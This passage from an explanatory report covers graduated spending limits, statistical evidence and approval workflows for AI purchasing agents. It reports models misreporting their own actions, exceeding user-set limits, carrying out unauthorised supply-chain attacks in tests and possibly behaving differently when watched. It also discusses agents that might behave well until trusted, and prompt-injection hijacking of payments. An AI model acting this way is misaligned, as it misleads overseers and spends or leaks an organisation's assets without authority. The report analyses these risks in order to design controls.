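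Suppose the illustrative firm uses windows of 50 purchases, sets τ at 4% and has no automatic scorer. Over four months, staff correct 6, 4, 3 and then 1 of the agent's purchases. The correction rate falls from 12% to 2%, so the agent meets both remaining conditions and the purchasing manager may promote it. If staff had instead corrected one purchase every month, the agent would have a better record, with a rate of 2% throughout, but it would fail the improvement condition because its rate had not fallen. An agent with no corrections three windows earlier can't pass either, since its rate cannot fall below zero. A firm could fix this by waiving the improvement condition for any agent that has stayed below τ for four windows in a row.

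The condition also makes promotion slow. An agent needs at least four windows, or 200 purchases, which takes the illustrative agent four months. Promotion takes longer still if the firm keeps separate records for each skill. If only 10 of the agent's 50 monthly purchases were cloud orders, it would need at least 20 months to qualify in that skill. The firm could use smaller windows, but each would then contain less evidence.

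Weber and Taneja base demotion on a rate so that ordinary errors don't move an agent back and forth. But one terrible purchase in 50 raises the correction rate by only two percentage points, which may not trigger a demotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, requires immediate demotion after any critical error and lets any team member trigger it without formal approval. It recommends at least three, five and eight working cycles before successive promotions. Fast demotion and slow promotion suit spending better, because an unnecessary demotion takes some staff time, while a late one can cost as much as the agent is allowed to spend.

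Weber and Taneja also ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part. One language model wrote answers using an openly available collection of professional material, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including whether the advice was practical and whether it stayed within safe bounds. The average score was 0.717 when the first model only looked up relevant passages, and 0.957 after the system had turned the material into a structured account of the expert's method. On prompts about a new topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for practical advice fell to 0.770. Changing how the system generated answers raised these scores to 0.957 and 0.905.

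The pilot did not test whether the promotion rule is safe. Weber and Taneja report no promotions or correction rates, and a model assigned all the scores before any person had checked the answers. They acknowledge that the pilot also lacks confidence intervals and significance tests. At most, it suggests that software can detect a drop in quality and sometimes repair it.

### Who promotes, and what counts

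In the AWS design, the software promotes the agent without human approval, removing the rule that blocked the extra tools when the score qualifies. Weber and Taneja insist on human authorisation, and for spending they seem right. Promotions are rare, so deciding on them takes little time. A higher limit also lets the agent spend more of the organisation's money, and a delegation of authority normally reserves that decision for named people.

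AIP offers a compromise in which agents rise automatically, up to a ceiling that an administrator sets for each resource. In its main example, an agent proposes adding servers to a computing cluster. After six months its record qualifies it for automatic approval, but the administrator has set a lower ceiling because of capacity and cost, so people still approve every change. The illustrative firm could likewise let its agent rise through the tiers for monthly subscriptions but require approval for every annual contract, however good the agent's record.

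The two designs also measure different things. The Digital Apprentice counts human corrections, so it depends on people checking the work, and the correction rate falls when reviewers are careless as well as when the agent does well. AWS's score depends mostly on how the agent works, with consistency, compliance and efficiency making up 55% of it. An agent could do well on all three while buying licences nobody needs. Accuracy makes up only 25%. If an agent's accuracy fell from 98 to 70, its total would drop by 7 points, so an agent that started at 85 would stay in T3. A firm that adopts this design for purchasing should probably give accuracy more weight or set a minimum accuracy score.

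### When the model changes

Neither design resets the agent's record when the model changes. AWS requires tests whenever developers change the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions. These include simulated attacks, and a single unauthorised tool call in any of them blocks the release. Switching to another model would presumably count as a configuration change, but a provider may update a model without its customers changing anything. AWS doesn't say whether a new version inherits the old version's score. If it does, 40 of the 50 purchases in the window will still be the old version's after the new version has made its first ten.

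AIP illustrates the problem with invented figures. After a model update, an agent's accuracy over its last 50 graded requests falls from 0.93 to 0.82, while its all-time accuracy is still 0.91. The agent loses a level because AIP uses the 50-request rolling window, but only after the new model has made the mistakes. The example also shows why a rule should state how far an agent falls. AIP moves the agent down one level, to "Supervised", although 0.82 is below that level's own demotion threshold of 0.83.

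The Digital Apprentice rejects an update from its own training process if quality scores fall. When performance drops later, Weber and Taneja distinguish between a worse agent, a change in how the human expert works and a change in the scoring criteria. This distinction is useful for purchasing because, if the illustrative firm tightened its purchasing policy, staff would correct more purchases even though the agent had not changed, and going back to the old model would not help. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, demotes an agent automatically if a model upgrade pushes one of its measures past a threshold. This also means waiting for results to get worse, although the decline may appear in repeated tests before it affects real work.

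Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reconsidering authority at the moment of the change. He distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. A log of 200 good purchases is still a true record after the model changes, but it may no longer describe the agent that is about to spend money. The organisation can then do one of three things:

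- reduce the agent's authority until it has new evidence
- keep only those permissions whose evidence still applies
- keep everything, if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, simulated sellers asked Claude Opus 5.5 nine times to pay again for data it had already bought, and it refused every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company and generation, paid again all nine times. If a firm switched from Opus to Sonnet and kept the old record, the record would show an agent that refuses duplicate payments, although the new one makes them. The sensible default is therefore to reduce the limits first when the model changes. After a small change to the prompt, the firm could reasonably keep the limits as they are if the agent passed its tests again. Shajari tested replacing a model in a simulated trading system but did not test raising authority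 gradually.

### Limits in dollars

The illustrative firm adopts AWS's four tiers with a safety floor of 80, and adds Weber and Taneja's rule that a person must authorise each promotion. It counts completed purchases, and attaches these invented limits:

| Tier | Largest purchase without approval | Total over any 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None; the agent recommends and people buy | None |
| T2 | $100 | $2,000 |
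| T3 | $500 | $5,000 |
| T4 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The agent is in T2. Its total has stayed above 76 for 50 purchases and is now 84.4, with a safety score of 92. The purchasing manager reads the log, finds nothing odd and authorises the promotion. The payment software, which the agent cannot change, raises the limits to $500 and $5,000. The other terms of the grant stay the same, so the agent can still buy only monthly plans from approved sellers.

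Three weeks later, the agent has tried several times to order from sellers not on the list. The payment software blocked each attempt, but the agent's safety score has fallen from 92 to 78. Safety counts for a fifth of the total, so the total drops by only 2.8 points to 81.6, which is still inside T3's range. But a safety score of 78 is below the floor, so the limits return to $100 and $2,000 before the next purchase. To get back into T3, the agent must raise its safety score above the floor, keep its total above 76 for another 50 purchases and get the manager's authorisation again.

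If the agent had already spent $3,500 in the past 30 days, then after the demotion it is $1,500 over its new limit and can buy nothing until older purchases drop out of the total. Its monthly plans continue until someone cancels them. The software may also have approved a $400 order just before the demotion but not yet paid for it. AIP lets actions already under way finish, since they were permitted when they began. Shajari instead gives each version of an agent's authority a number and attaches that number to every approval. If the number has changed by the time the action is due, the software rejects the action and the agent has to ask again. The second approach is safer for payments because a delay usually does little harm and recovering the money can be hard, although it can't stop a payment that the bank has already accepted.

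### Weighing errors by what they cost

Both designs count actions without adjusting for the amount of money involved. Suppose the agent has reached T4 and makes 49 purchases of $40 and one of $5,000. The correction rate is 2% whether its only mistake is overpaying by $5 on a $40 licence or spending the $5,000 on something useless. If accuracy is the share of correct purchases, either error lowers the AWS score by half a point.

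A loss-weighted measure separates the two cases:

Loss rate = money lost through errors ÷ total money committed

The $5 error gives a loss rate of 0.07%, while the $5,000 error gives 72%. The loss on a useless contract is the full commitment, not just the first payment.

Payment regulators already work this way. EU rules, as explained in guidance from the EU's banking authority (EBA), allowed a payment company to skip a strict identity check on an online card payment of up to €100 if its card fraud rate was 0.13% or lower. For payments up to €250, the rate had to be 0.06% or lower. The relevant chapter, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, calculates that rate by value and counts fraudulent payments even if the company recovered the money. The illustrative firm could copy both ideas. It might allow a loss rate of up to 3% for promotion to T3, which is $60 on $2,000 of spending,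 but only 0.5% for promotion to T4, or $25 on $5,000. It could also count refunded mistakes in full, because a seller's willingness to refund is not evidence of the agent's judgement.

Weighting questions by cost can change a model's score a great deal. Chen and colleagues also gave their models 76 financial research questions. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available marks when every question counted equally, but 65.5% when they weighted the questions by what each had cost to answer. All 12 models scored worse under cost weighting because they tended to do worse on the questions that cost more. Most of that cost was for running the models rather than for buying data, so the figures don't show that agents make worse decisions on large purchases. The researchers' measure of waste is also easy to misread, because it counts the whole cost of a failed payment task as wasted, even if the only error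 was a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent.

A loss rate also misses some serious errors. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction and loses $1, the rate barely changes, although the same weakness could cost $5,000 in a higher tier. Leaking the firm's bank details costs nothing on the day it happens. For errors like these, the firm needs the safety floor or a severity grade. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, uses a language model to grade severity from 0 to 10. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling agents' access to information, gives more weight to evidence from riskier operations when it estimates how far to trust an agent.

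An agent's loss rate on small purchases also doesn't show how it would handle large ones. Online marketplaces have faced the same problem. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) notes that a user can build a good reputation in small transactions and then cheat in large ones. *ReputationPro* (2013) calls this the value imbalance problem and argues that trust should depend on the coming transaction as well as on past ones. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) tests a remedy that lowers a seller's reputation more when the failed transaction is larger, but this helps only after a large failure has happened.

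An AI agent can cause the same loss without planning such a betrayal. It may compare $40 subscriptions well but misread the terms of a $5,000 contract, or a dishonest seller may wait until the agent's spending limit is high enough to be worth exploiting. The firm can guard against this by making each promotion partial at first. When the agent enters T3, the purchasing manager could approve its first 20 purchases between $100 and $500, and let it buy alone in that range only if those purchases go well.

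## What a good track record proves

Suppose the illustrative firm keeps its agent at the $100 limit for ten months. The agent makes 500 purchases, and nobody finds an error in any of them. The purchasing manager now wants to raise the limit to $5,000, the figure for the firm's top tier. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- The log recorded the agent's errors accurately.
- The agent that will spend the money is the same agent that built the record.
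- Future purchases will resemble past ones.
- The agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is judging it.

If all of these are true, the agent's past error rate is a fair guide to its future error rate, and a low enough rate justifies a higher spending limit. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. Even if they are all true, 500 purchases without an error are weaker evidence than the manager might hope.

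### The rule of three

Assume for now that all four premises hold and that errors are independent, so a mistake on one purchase makes a mistake on another no more likely. Call the agent's true error rate p. The chance that it makes n purchases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that gets 6% of its purchases wrong still has a 4.5% chance of making 50 in a row without an error. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, the 95% upper bound, is the value of p for which

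(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to the illustrative agent and assumes that a wrong purchase loses the whole sum.

| Purchases without an error | Time needed at 50 a month | Upper bound on error rate | Bound on average loss, $100 purchase | Bound on average loss, $5,000 purchase |
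|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 month | 6% | $6 | $300 |
| 500 | 10 months | 0.6% | $0.60 | $30 |
| 5,000 | More than 8 years | 0.06% | $0.06 | $3 |
| 25,000 | Almost 42 years | 0.012% | About $0.01 | $0.60 |

The true error rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the record can't show that. An agent with perfect accuracy over AWS's 50-action window could still have a true error rate of one action in 17.

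Records that contain errors prove even less. If staff corrected one purchase in 50, the observed correction rate is 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 9%. The agent that qualified for promotion under the Digital Apprentice rule had this record in the final month, and the illustrative firm allowed a correction rate of up to 4%.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an agent will be promoted by luck. Suppose an agent's true correction rate is 8%, twice the firm's maximum. In a month with 50 purchases, it has a 23% chance of meeting the maximum by needing two or fewer corrections. Over four months, its chance of doing so at least once is 64%. If the firm instead combines the four months and allows eight corrections in 200 purchases, the chance falls to about 2%. So a firm should decide in advance which purchases will count, and shouldn't keep testing until the agent has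 a good month.

### From $100 to $5,000

If the agent's error rate is at most 0.6%, it loses at most $0.60 on average on a $100 purchase. If the limit rises to $5,000 and the error rate stays the same, it could lose an average of $30 on a purchase at the new limit. Both amounts are 0.6% of the money spent, so the difference doesn't matter to a firm that can absorb one loss of $5,000 as easily as fifty losses of $100. A firm whose agent normally spends $2,000 a month would probably find the single loss harder to absorb.

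A firm can also work backwards from T, the average loss it will tolerate on a purchase. A record of n clean purchases supports a limit of at most T × n ÷ 3. If T is $3, each clean purchase supports $1 of the limit, so the agent would need 100 clean purchases for a $100 limit, 500 for a $500 limit and 5,000 for a $5,000 limit. Under this rule, the manager's agent qualifies for the firm's T3 limit but is far short of the record needed for T4.

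Even this is generous, because it assumes that large purchases resemble small ones. The agent's record contains no purchase above $100, so for $5,000 purchases n is zero and the rule of three gives no bound. A $40 plan has a public price and standard terms, while a $5,000 contract may involve a negotiated discount, a minimum term and an email exchange with a salesperson.

The firm could get the missing evidence by having a person approve the agent's large purchases for a while. Fifty clean purchases would bound the error rate at 6%, but the firm would have committed $250,000 by then. The shorter trial of 20 approved purchases, suggested earlier for an agent entering T3, works only as a check for gross faults. An agent that gets half its purchases wrong has about one chance in a million of passing, but 20 clean purchases bound the error rate only at about 14%, or $70 on a $500 purchase.

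It would be cheaper to test the agent's judgement on past purchases, as Oliver suggests for cost management, but this can't show how the agent would respond to a seller who is negotiating with it.

### Rare losses and shared causes

Some mistakes cost more than the purchase. A $40 subscription might come with terms that let the supplier resell the firm's customer data. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 leads to such a mistake and loses the firm $20,000. The average loss is then $20 per purchase, half the price of the agent's average order. Yet the agent has a 61% chance of making 500 purchases without any such loss, so a perfect record is the most likely result. To guard against these losses, the firm has to rely on other controls, such as having a lawyer check each new seller's terms once.

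An agent also tends to repeat a misreading, so its errors are rarely independent. Suppose its 500 purchases covered only 20 products, with 25 orders for each. If it worked out the right choice once per product and then repeated it, the record contains 20 independent decisions, and the bound on its error rate is 14% instead of 0.6%.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use an approximation for this:

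Effective number of purchases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of purchases in each group, and r measures how strongly errors within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 25 purchases per product and r at 0.2, the 500 purchases provide as much evidence as about 86 independent ones, which gives a bound of 3.5%.

Shared causes of error also make large monthly losses much more likely. The firm's T4 limits allow four purchases of $5,000 in 30 days. If each has a 0.6% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of losing all $20,000 is less than one in 700 million. If a single flaw would make all four wrong, the chance is 0.6%, or about one month in 14 years. The average loss per purchase is the same in both cases, so a limit based only on averages would not account for the added risk.

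### Errors that never reach the log

A purchase counts as clean when nobody has found anything wrong with it, but reviewers can miss errors. If they catch only a share d of them, the bound on the error rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For the agent's 500 purchases, that is 1.2% if reviewers catch half the errors and 3% if they catch one in five.

Some errors also take time to appear. An unused licence looks fine until somebody checks whether anyone has logged in, and a steep renewal price shows up only at renewal. If problems typically take three months to appear, the agent's last 150 purchases are still weak evidence. The remaining 350 give a bound of about 0.9%.

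The log is especially unreliable if it depends on the agent's own account. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, its inaccurate reports covered both actions it had performed and actions it had not. With a model like that, 500 clean entries could mean only that the agent had reported success 500 times. The illustrative firm should build the log from payment records and suppliers' receipts, and ask the employees whether they got what they requested.

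### When a change should reset the record

The Astra tests also give reason to doubt that a model's track record applies to its successor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The press accounts draw largely on one Wall Street Journal report and give no error rates, so the size of the change is unclear.

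Such a change could easily look like an improvement in a purchasing log. Suppose the old version of the agent gave up on five of its 50 requests a month because a checkout page failed. The new version completes all 50, but in two cases it does so by pasting the firm's contract terms into an outside website. The payments themselves are all permitted, so the payment software detects no problem, and the completion rate rises from 90% to 100%.

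The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found large differences between models that OpenAI did release. It put them in simulated computer networks and counted how often they carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The jump from 6.3% to 29.2% is large, but the zero is less certain because GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, and zero attacks in, say, 50 runs would not rule out a true rate of nearly 6%.

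These were hacking tests with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, so the rates don't apply to buying software. But the tests show that a firm can't assume a newer model from the same company will stay within limits at least as well as the old one. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

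A change should reset the record to the extent that it could alter the agent's decisions. For the illustrative firm, sensible defaults would be:

| Change | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same model | The count of clean purchases returns to zero |
| Prompt edit that affects how the agent chooses | The count returns to zero unless a replay shows the same decisions |
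| Prompt edit that affects only wording or layout | The count stands if a small replay shows no difference |
| New tool | The count returns to zero for any task in which the agent can use the tool |
| New approved seller | The count stands for the other sellers and starts at zero for the new one |
| New purchasing policy | Staff mark the old purchases again under the new policy |

A replay gives the new version the same requests and saved web pages that the old version saw, without letting it pay. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so its error rate is at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the firm replays all 500 purchases and finds no disagreement, the rule of three bounds each rate at 0.6%, so the new version's error rate is at most about 1.2%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the firm can be only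 90% confident in the sum. If it replays just 50 purchases and again finds no disagreement, the bound rises to 6.6%.

Replaying 500 purchases costs $750 at the earlier figure of $1.50 in tokens per task, and the firm can do it in a day instead of waiting ten months for a new record. The comparison has to include every step the agent takes as well as the product it chooses, or it would miss an agent that picks the right licence but leaks the contract terms in the process. A firm that can't tell when its provider updates the model could replay the same 20 requests every week for $30.

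### Behaviour under observation

AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the tests as simulations. This casts as much doubt on good results as on bad ones, because a model that can tell someone is checking its work may act differently later than it did in a replay or a supervised trial.

This can happen even if the model has no long-term plan. Suppose the purchasing form has an "awaiting approval" field while the agent is in T2, and the firm removes the field at T3. Training may have rewarded the agent for comparing options carefully when a person was about to read the result, so the agent may stop doing this once the field is gone. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the form identical in every tier and checking a random sample of purchases after the agent has finished.

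The problem is worse if the agent, or someone influencing it, wants a higher limit. Economists have studied such behaviour between people for decades. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, assumes that one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and that only actions can show reliability. The other party then benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate information or useful service. A friend would do that anyway, but an enemy does it to gain larger opportunities, and at some point finds it worthwhile to exploit the trust. In Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of the pattern, early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which destroys the trust.

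An enemy doesn't need much patience to wait for a larger payoff. Even if it values money 10% less for every month it has to wait, $5,000 in ten months is worth about $1,740 to it now, compared with the $100 it could get by cheating immediately.

A clean record at low stakes is no evidence against the possibility that an agent is behaving well only until its limit is raised. Suppose the firm starts by thinking there is a 1% chance that its agent would exploit a higher limit. If such an agent would behave as well at a $100 limit as an honest one, both are equally likely to make 500 clean purchases. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability is still 1% after those purchases.

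Sobel's model fits a dishonest seller who waits for a purchasing agent's limit to rise, and it would also fit an AI system that pursued its own goals across many tasks. An ordinary purchasing agent is not much like Sobel's enemy, because it stops after handling a request and gains nothing from a higher limit. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how people delegate to AI systems, draws on the related economic idea that uncertainty about a partner's type can encourage that partner to imitate a particular type.

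### Starting small

Several economic models support starting with low limits. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two long-term partners are unsure about each other. They set the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. Only one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by abandoning alone) survives a strong condition on renegotiating the terms, and in it the partners start small.

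*Starting Small and Commitment* examines the most efficient equilibria in the same kind of partnership. The stakes generally begin low and grow, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe a situation closer to a firm with a purchasing agent. In each period, a principal (the party that delegates) sets the size of a project, and the agent cooperates or betrays. The payoffs grow with the size of the project.

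These models assume that the agent cares about future payoffs. A person who may earn a higher limit through good work has a reason to be careful, so raising limits in steps motivates people as well as testing them. It doesn't motivate present AI agents. The chance of a $5,000 limit doesn't make an AI agent more careful at $100, and lowering its limit doesn't improve its judgement unless somebody also changes its prompt or retrains it. The company that sells the agent does care about its own reputation, so some of the theory may apply to the seller instead.

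The size of each increase also matters. *Starting Small*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, describes an experiment in which people played a prisoners' dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The paper assumes that some people cooperate on principle, as long as the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. Starting small can then encourage cooperation if the second round's stakes are larger, "but not too much larger". If the second round is worth 50 times as much, an unprincipled player gives up little by cooperating in the first and waiting to betray the other in the second. The proposed jump from $100 to $5,000 is also 50-fold. We can't get the right ratio for software from an experiment on people, but the same logic applies to any seller willing to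 wait.

The model that applies best to AI agents concerns ability instead of motives. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes buyers who find a supplier in a less developed country and don't know if it can handle a large project. A buyer can test the supplier with a trial order, and whether it does so depends on the risk and the cost of searching for another supplier. A trial can be useful even if the supplier or AI agent isn't scheming, but it has to require the same skills as the large project.

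Economic theory doesn't always predict that authority grows with good behaviour. *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018) models a principal who relies on an agent to judge investment projects. In each round, the principal either freezes spending, which gives both sides nothing, or lets the agent decide whether to adopt the project. The principal wants only good projects, but the agent wants to adopt all of them. To reward restraint today, the principal allows the agent some bad projects later, but can't credibly promise to do so forever. In the best arrangements, where neither side can do better without making the other worse off, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. The organisation ends up with less revenue but a higher yield on what it invests.

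The assumption of low standards fits a purchasing agent quite well, because it is instructed to fulfil requests and may be biased towards buying. But the reward in the model is permission to make bad purchases later, which is worth nothing to the agent. The model is therefore no reason to cut a well-behaved AI agent's limits over time, though it is a reason not to treat ever-growing authority as the natural course of delegation.

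### Earned authority or fixed limits

In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The guidance on agents that accompanies this Singapore consensus supports earned authority. Its principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The organisation can relax its approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. Developers should use performance data to adjust the agent's autonomy instead of setting it once. The reason given is that people can't approve every step once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions.

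The opposing view is that an agent's authority should depend on how much a mistake could cost and whether the firm could reverse it, however good the agent's record. The strongest argument for fixed limits is that they work even if all four premises about the record are false. Promoting an agent from T2 to T4 raises the firm's largest possible direct loss tenfold, whatever the error rate, and the firm knows this before the agent buys anything.

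Supporters of earned authority can reply that nobody asks this much of people. A new manager at Oscar Health may approve a $100,000 invoice without first making 5,000 clean purchases, and the firm may never measure that manager's error rate. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person who approves its purchases, a permanently low limit wastes staff time and may not prevent any losses. Fixed limits also depend on guesses about a purchase's consequences. A $100 monthly plan looks small and easy to cancel, but cancelling becomes hard once twenty employees have stored their files in it.

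The manager's limit, however, is fixed, and five good years in the job don't raise it unless the company promotes the person.

Malenko (2019) uses a model to suggest how to combine the two approaches. In the model, a division manager wants to expand the division more than is good for the company, and only the manager sees which investment projects come up. Headquarters can audit a project, but at a cost. Under certain conditions, the best system gives the manager a spending account that headquarters tops up over time. The manager pays for small projects from this account, while headquarters audits any project above a set size and pays for it in full. Malenko also examines how the size of the account should depend on past performance.

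An AI agent's record could determine the size of its account, and the possible consequences of a purchase could determine whether a person must approve it. After 500 clean purchases, the illustrative firm could reasonably raise the monthly total from $2,000 to $5,000 for the kinds of plan the agent has been buying, since the record is evidence about those plans. It could also raise the limit on a single purchase towards $500, with a person approving the first few in the new range. Annual contracts, non-refundable orders and anything near $5,000 would still go to the purchasing manager, because even a perfect record of buying small monthly plans provides almost no evidence about how the agent would handle these purchases.

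## How approval workflows work and where to set the threshold

Suppose an employee of the illustrative firm asks for a data-analysis tool. The supplier sells it only by the year, for $1,200 in advance with no refund. The agent may buy only monthly plans of up to $100 on its own, so a person has to approve this order. An approval workflow is the series of steps from the request to the final check of the accounts. It should give the right person the facts needed to decide, and then make sure the firm pays only for what that person approved.

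### One purchase from request to audit

The agent files a request that lists the product, the seller, the full price including tax, the contract length and the employee's name. It attaches the quote, the contract terms and the pricing pages of the alternatives, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. If the contract renews automatically, the request should also give the renewal price.

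Software with fixed rules then compares the request with the firm's policy. It checks whether the seller is approved, whether the department has $1,200 left in its budget and whether the firm already owns a spare licence. A request that fails goes back to the agent, so nobody has to review it.

The same software picks the approver from the delegation of authority. The agent shouldn't choose, because it could send every order to the most lenient manager. Here the purchasing manager may commit $1,200, but if the manager had asked for the tool, someone else would have to approve it. Routing can go wrong through simple mistakes. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that sent an important audit paper to a junior employee because of a wrong entry in an "expertise" field. COSO is an internal control standards body sponsored by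 five American accounting and finance associations.

The manager now sees the order on a screen and approves or refuses it. Aident AI's *AI Agent Approval Workflow* (2026), a guide from a company that connects agents to other software, recommends building this screen from the exact order the system will send. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection could describe a dangerous order as routine. The screen should therefore use the order itself to show the seller, the receiving account, the amount and that the firm can't get a refund.

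After approval, payment software pays the supplier through its own login, which the agent cannot access. Software licences leave no delivery record, so the employee confirms that the tool works and that the licence covers the right number of users. At the end of the month, finance staff reconcile the approved order with the employee's confirmation and the card statement. They should then notice if the supplier charged $1,320 instead of the approved amount, or if a payment had no approval.

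Each step adds an entry to a log that the agent cannot edit. For systems with a significant impact, COSO suggests recording prompts, outputs, the model version, its settings and any plugins. An auditor who finds a $1,200 charge on the card statement should be able to trace it back to the approval, the person who gave it and the evidence that person saw. The auditor should also find exactly one payment for that approval.

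### Refusals, delays and changed prices

If the manager refuses, the software closes the order and records the reason. The agent may propose a cheaper tool, but the software should stop the agent from sending the same order to another manager or splitting it into smaller ones. Otherwise, an agent that keeps trying may reach a manager who is too busy to read the order carefully.

Silence should never count as approval. If the manager doesn't answer within two days, for example, the software can pass the request to a deputy with enough authority. If nobody answers before the quote expires, the request lapses. The software also has to save the request before asking for approval, because it may have restarted by the time the answer comes days later.

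If the supplier raises the price to $1,300 before the firm has paid, the manager has to decide again. An exact match is impractical for orders in a foreign currency, since the dollar amount changes daily. For these, the manager can approve a maximum, such as $1,250, and require every other detail to match. A lower price is also worth checking, because the supplier may have substituted a plan with fewer users.

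A connection can also fail just after the software sends a payment, leaving it unclear whether the money has gone. Trying again could pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, the software gives each order a unique number, and the payment service carries out only one payment per number. Programmers call this idempotency. Aident AI points out that it also matters when software pauses for approval. In LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, a step that pauses for approval restarts from its beginning when the answer arrives, so any action placed before the pause may happen twice.

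### What an approval covers

Suppose the workflow recorded only the manager's approval and left the agent to make the payment. The agent might then read an email claiming that the supplier had changed its bank account, and send the $1,200 to a thief. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system for this reason, and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

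Software can do this with a hash, the kind of short code that AP2 uses for orders. It calculates a hash when the manager approves the order and again just before payment. If the account, the price or the number of users has changed, the two hashes differ and the payment stops. Aident AI also cancels the approval if the firm's policy or the software action behind the order has changed.

An approval has to specify the action as well as the amount. *Agentic finance*, a guide from the treasury software maker Kyriba, describes a scenario in which an agent recommended 23 cash transfers in six weeks, all of which staff approved with a single click. One night the agent found a possible $14 million shortfall, started three more transfers and drew on the company's credit line. The scenario is based on conversations with several treasury teams and isn't a documented case, but it shows why approving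 23 transfers shouldn't give an agent permission to borrow.

Approvals should also expire, and work only once. A month after the manager says yes, the employee may have left or the department may have spent its budget. Someone who hijacked the agent could also use an unused approval to trigger a $1,200 order the firm no longer wants. For most purchases, it makes sense for the approval to expire with the quote, or after a few days if the quote has no end date.

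### Segregation of duties for agents

PYMNTS warns that an agent able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments removes the protection that segregation of duties provides. Suppose a thief emails the illustrative agent a fake invoice for $90, which is too small to trigger the $100 limit. If the agent is allowed to add suppliers, it creates a record containing the thief's bank account, approves the invoice because the details match that record, and pays. If it also writes purchase orders and confirms deliveries, the invoice would pass even a three-way match, because the agent produced both documents used to check it.

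The firm can prevent this by taking away any one of these powers, but taking away several is safer. The agent can find products and prepare orders. Finance staff add new suppliers and check their bank details through a contact that didn't come from the invoice. The manager approves large orders, payment software pays, and the employee confirms receipt. For purchases within the agent's limit, the fixed policy check replaces the manager's approval, so the agent still doesn't approve its own orders.

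Microsoft's Payables Agent already follows part of this pattern. It reads supplier invoices, matches them to existing data and prepares them for approval, but doesn't authorise payment, according to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026). ITWeb advises companies to check their existing approval rules against documents prepared by an agent, since they wrote those rules for documents entered by people.

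Giving the three duties to three AI agents is a weaker solution. If all three use the same model, one hidden instruction might work on all of them, and if they share a login, any one of them can carry out all three duties. Using a different model would help, but for payments, ordinary software with fixed rules seems the better choice, because text on an invoice can't change those rules.

Firms also need to separate the duties of the people around the agent. An engineer who edits the agent's prompt could tell it to prefer a friend's company, so the same engineer shouldn't approve the resulting orders. COSO therefore wants firms to separate the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its output. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, makes the same recommendation in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*.

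### Cost and side effects

An approver has to decide whether an action's cost and its other effects are acceptable, but a spending threshold covers only the cost. Suppose the illustrative agent finds a design licence that nobody has used for two months and proposes cancelling it. Cancelling is free and saves $40 a month, but the supplier will delete the files stored in the account. The agent also proposes a report that scans three years of cloud records, which costs $150 in computing but changes nothing.

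If an agent needs approval only for actions that cost more than $100, a manager has to approve a harmless report that costs more than that, while the agent can delete files without asking. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because deleting the files costs nothing.

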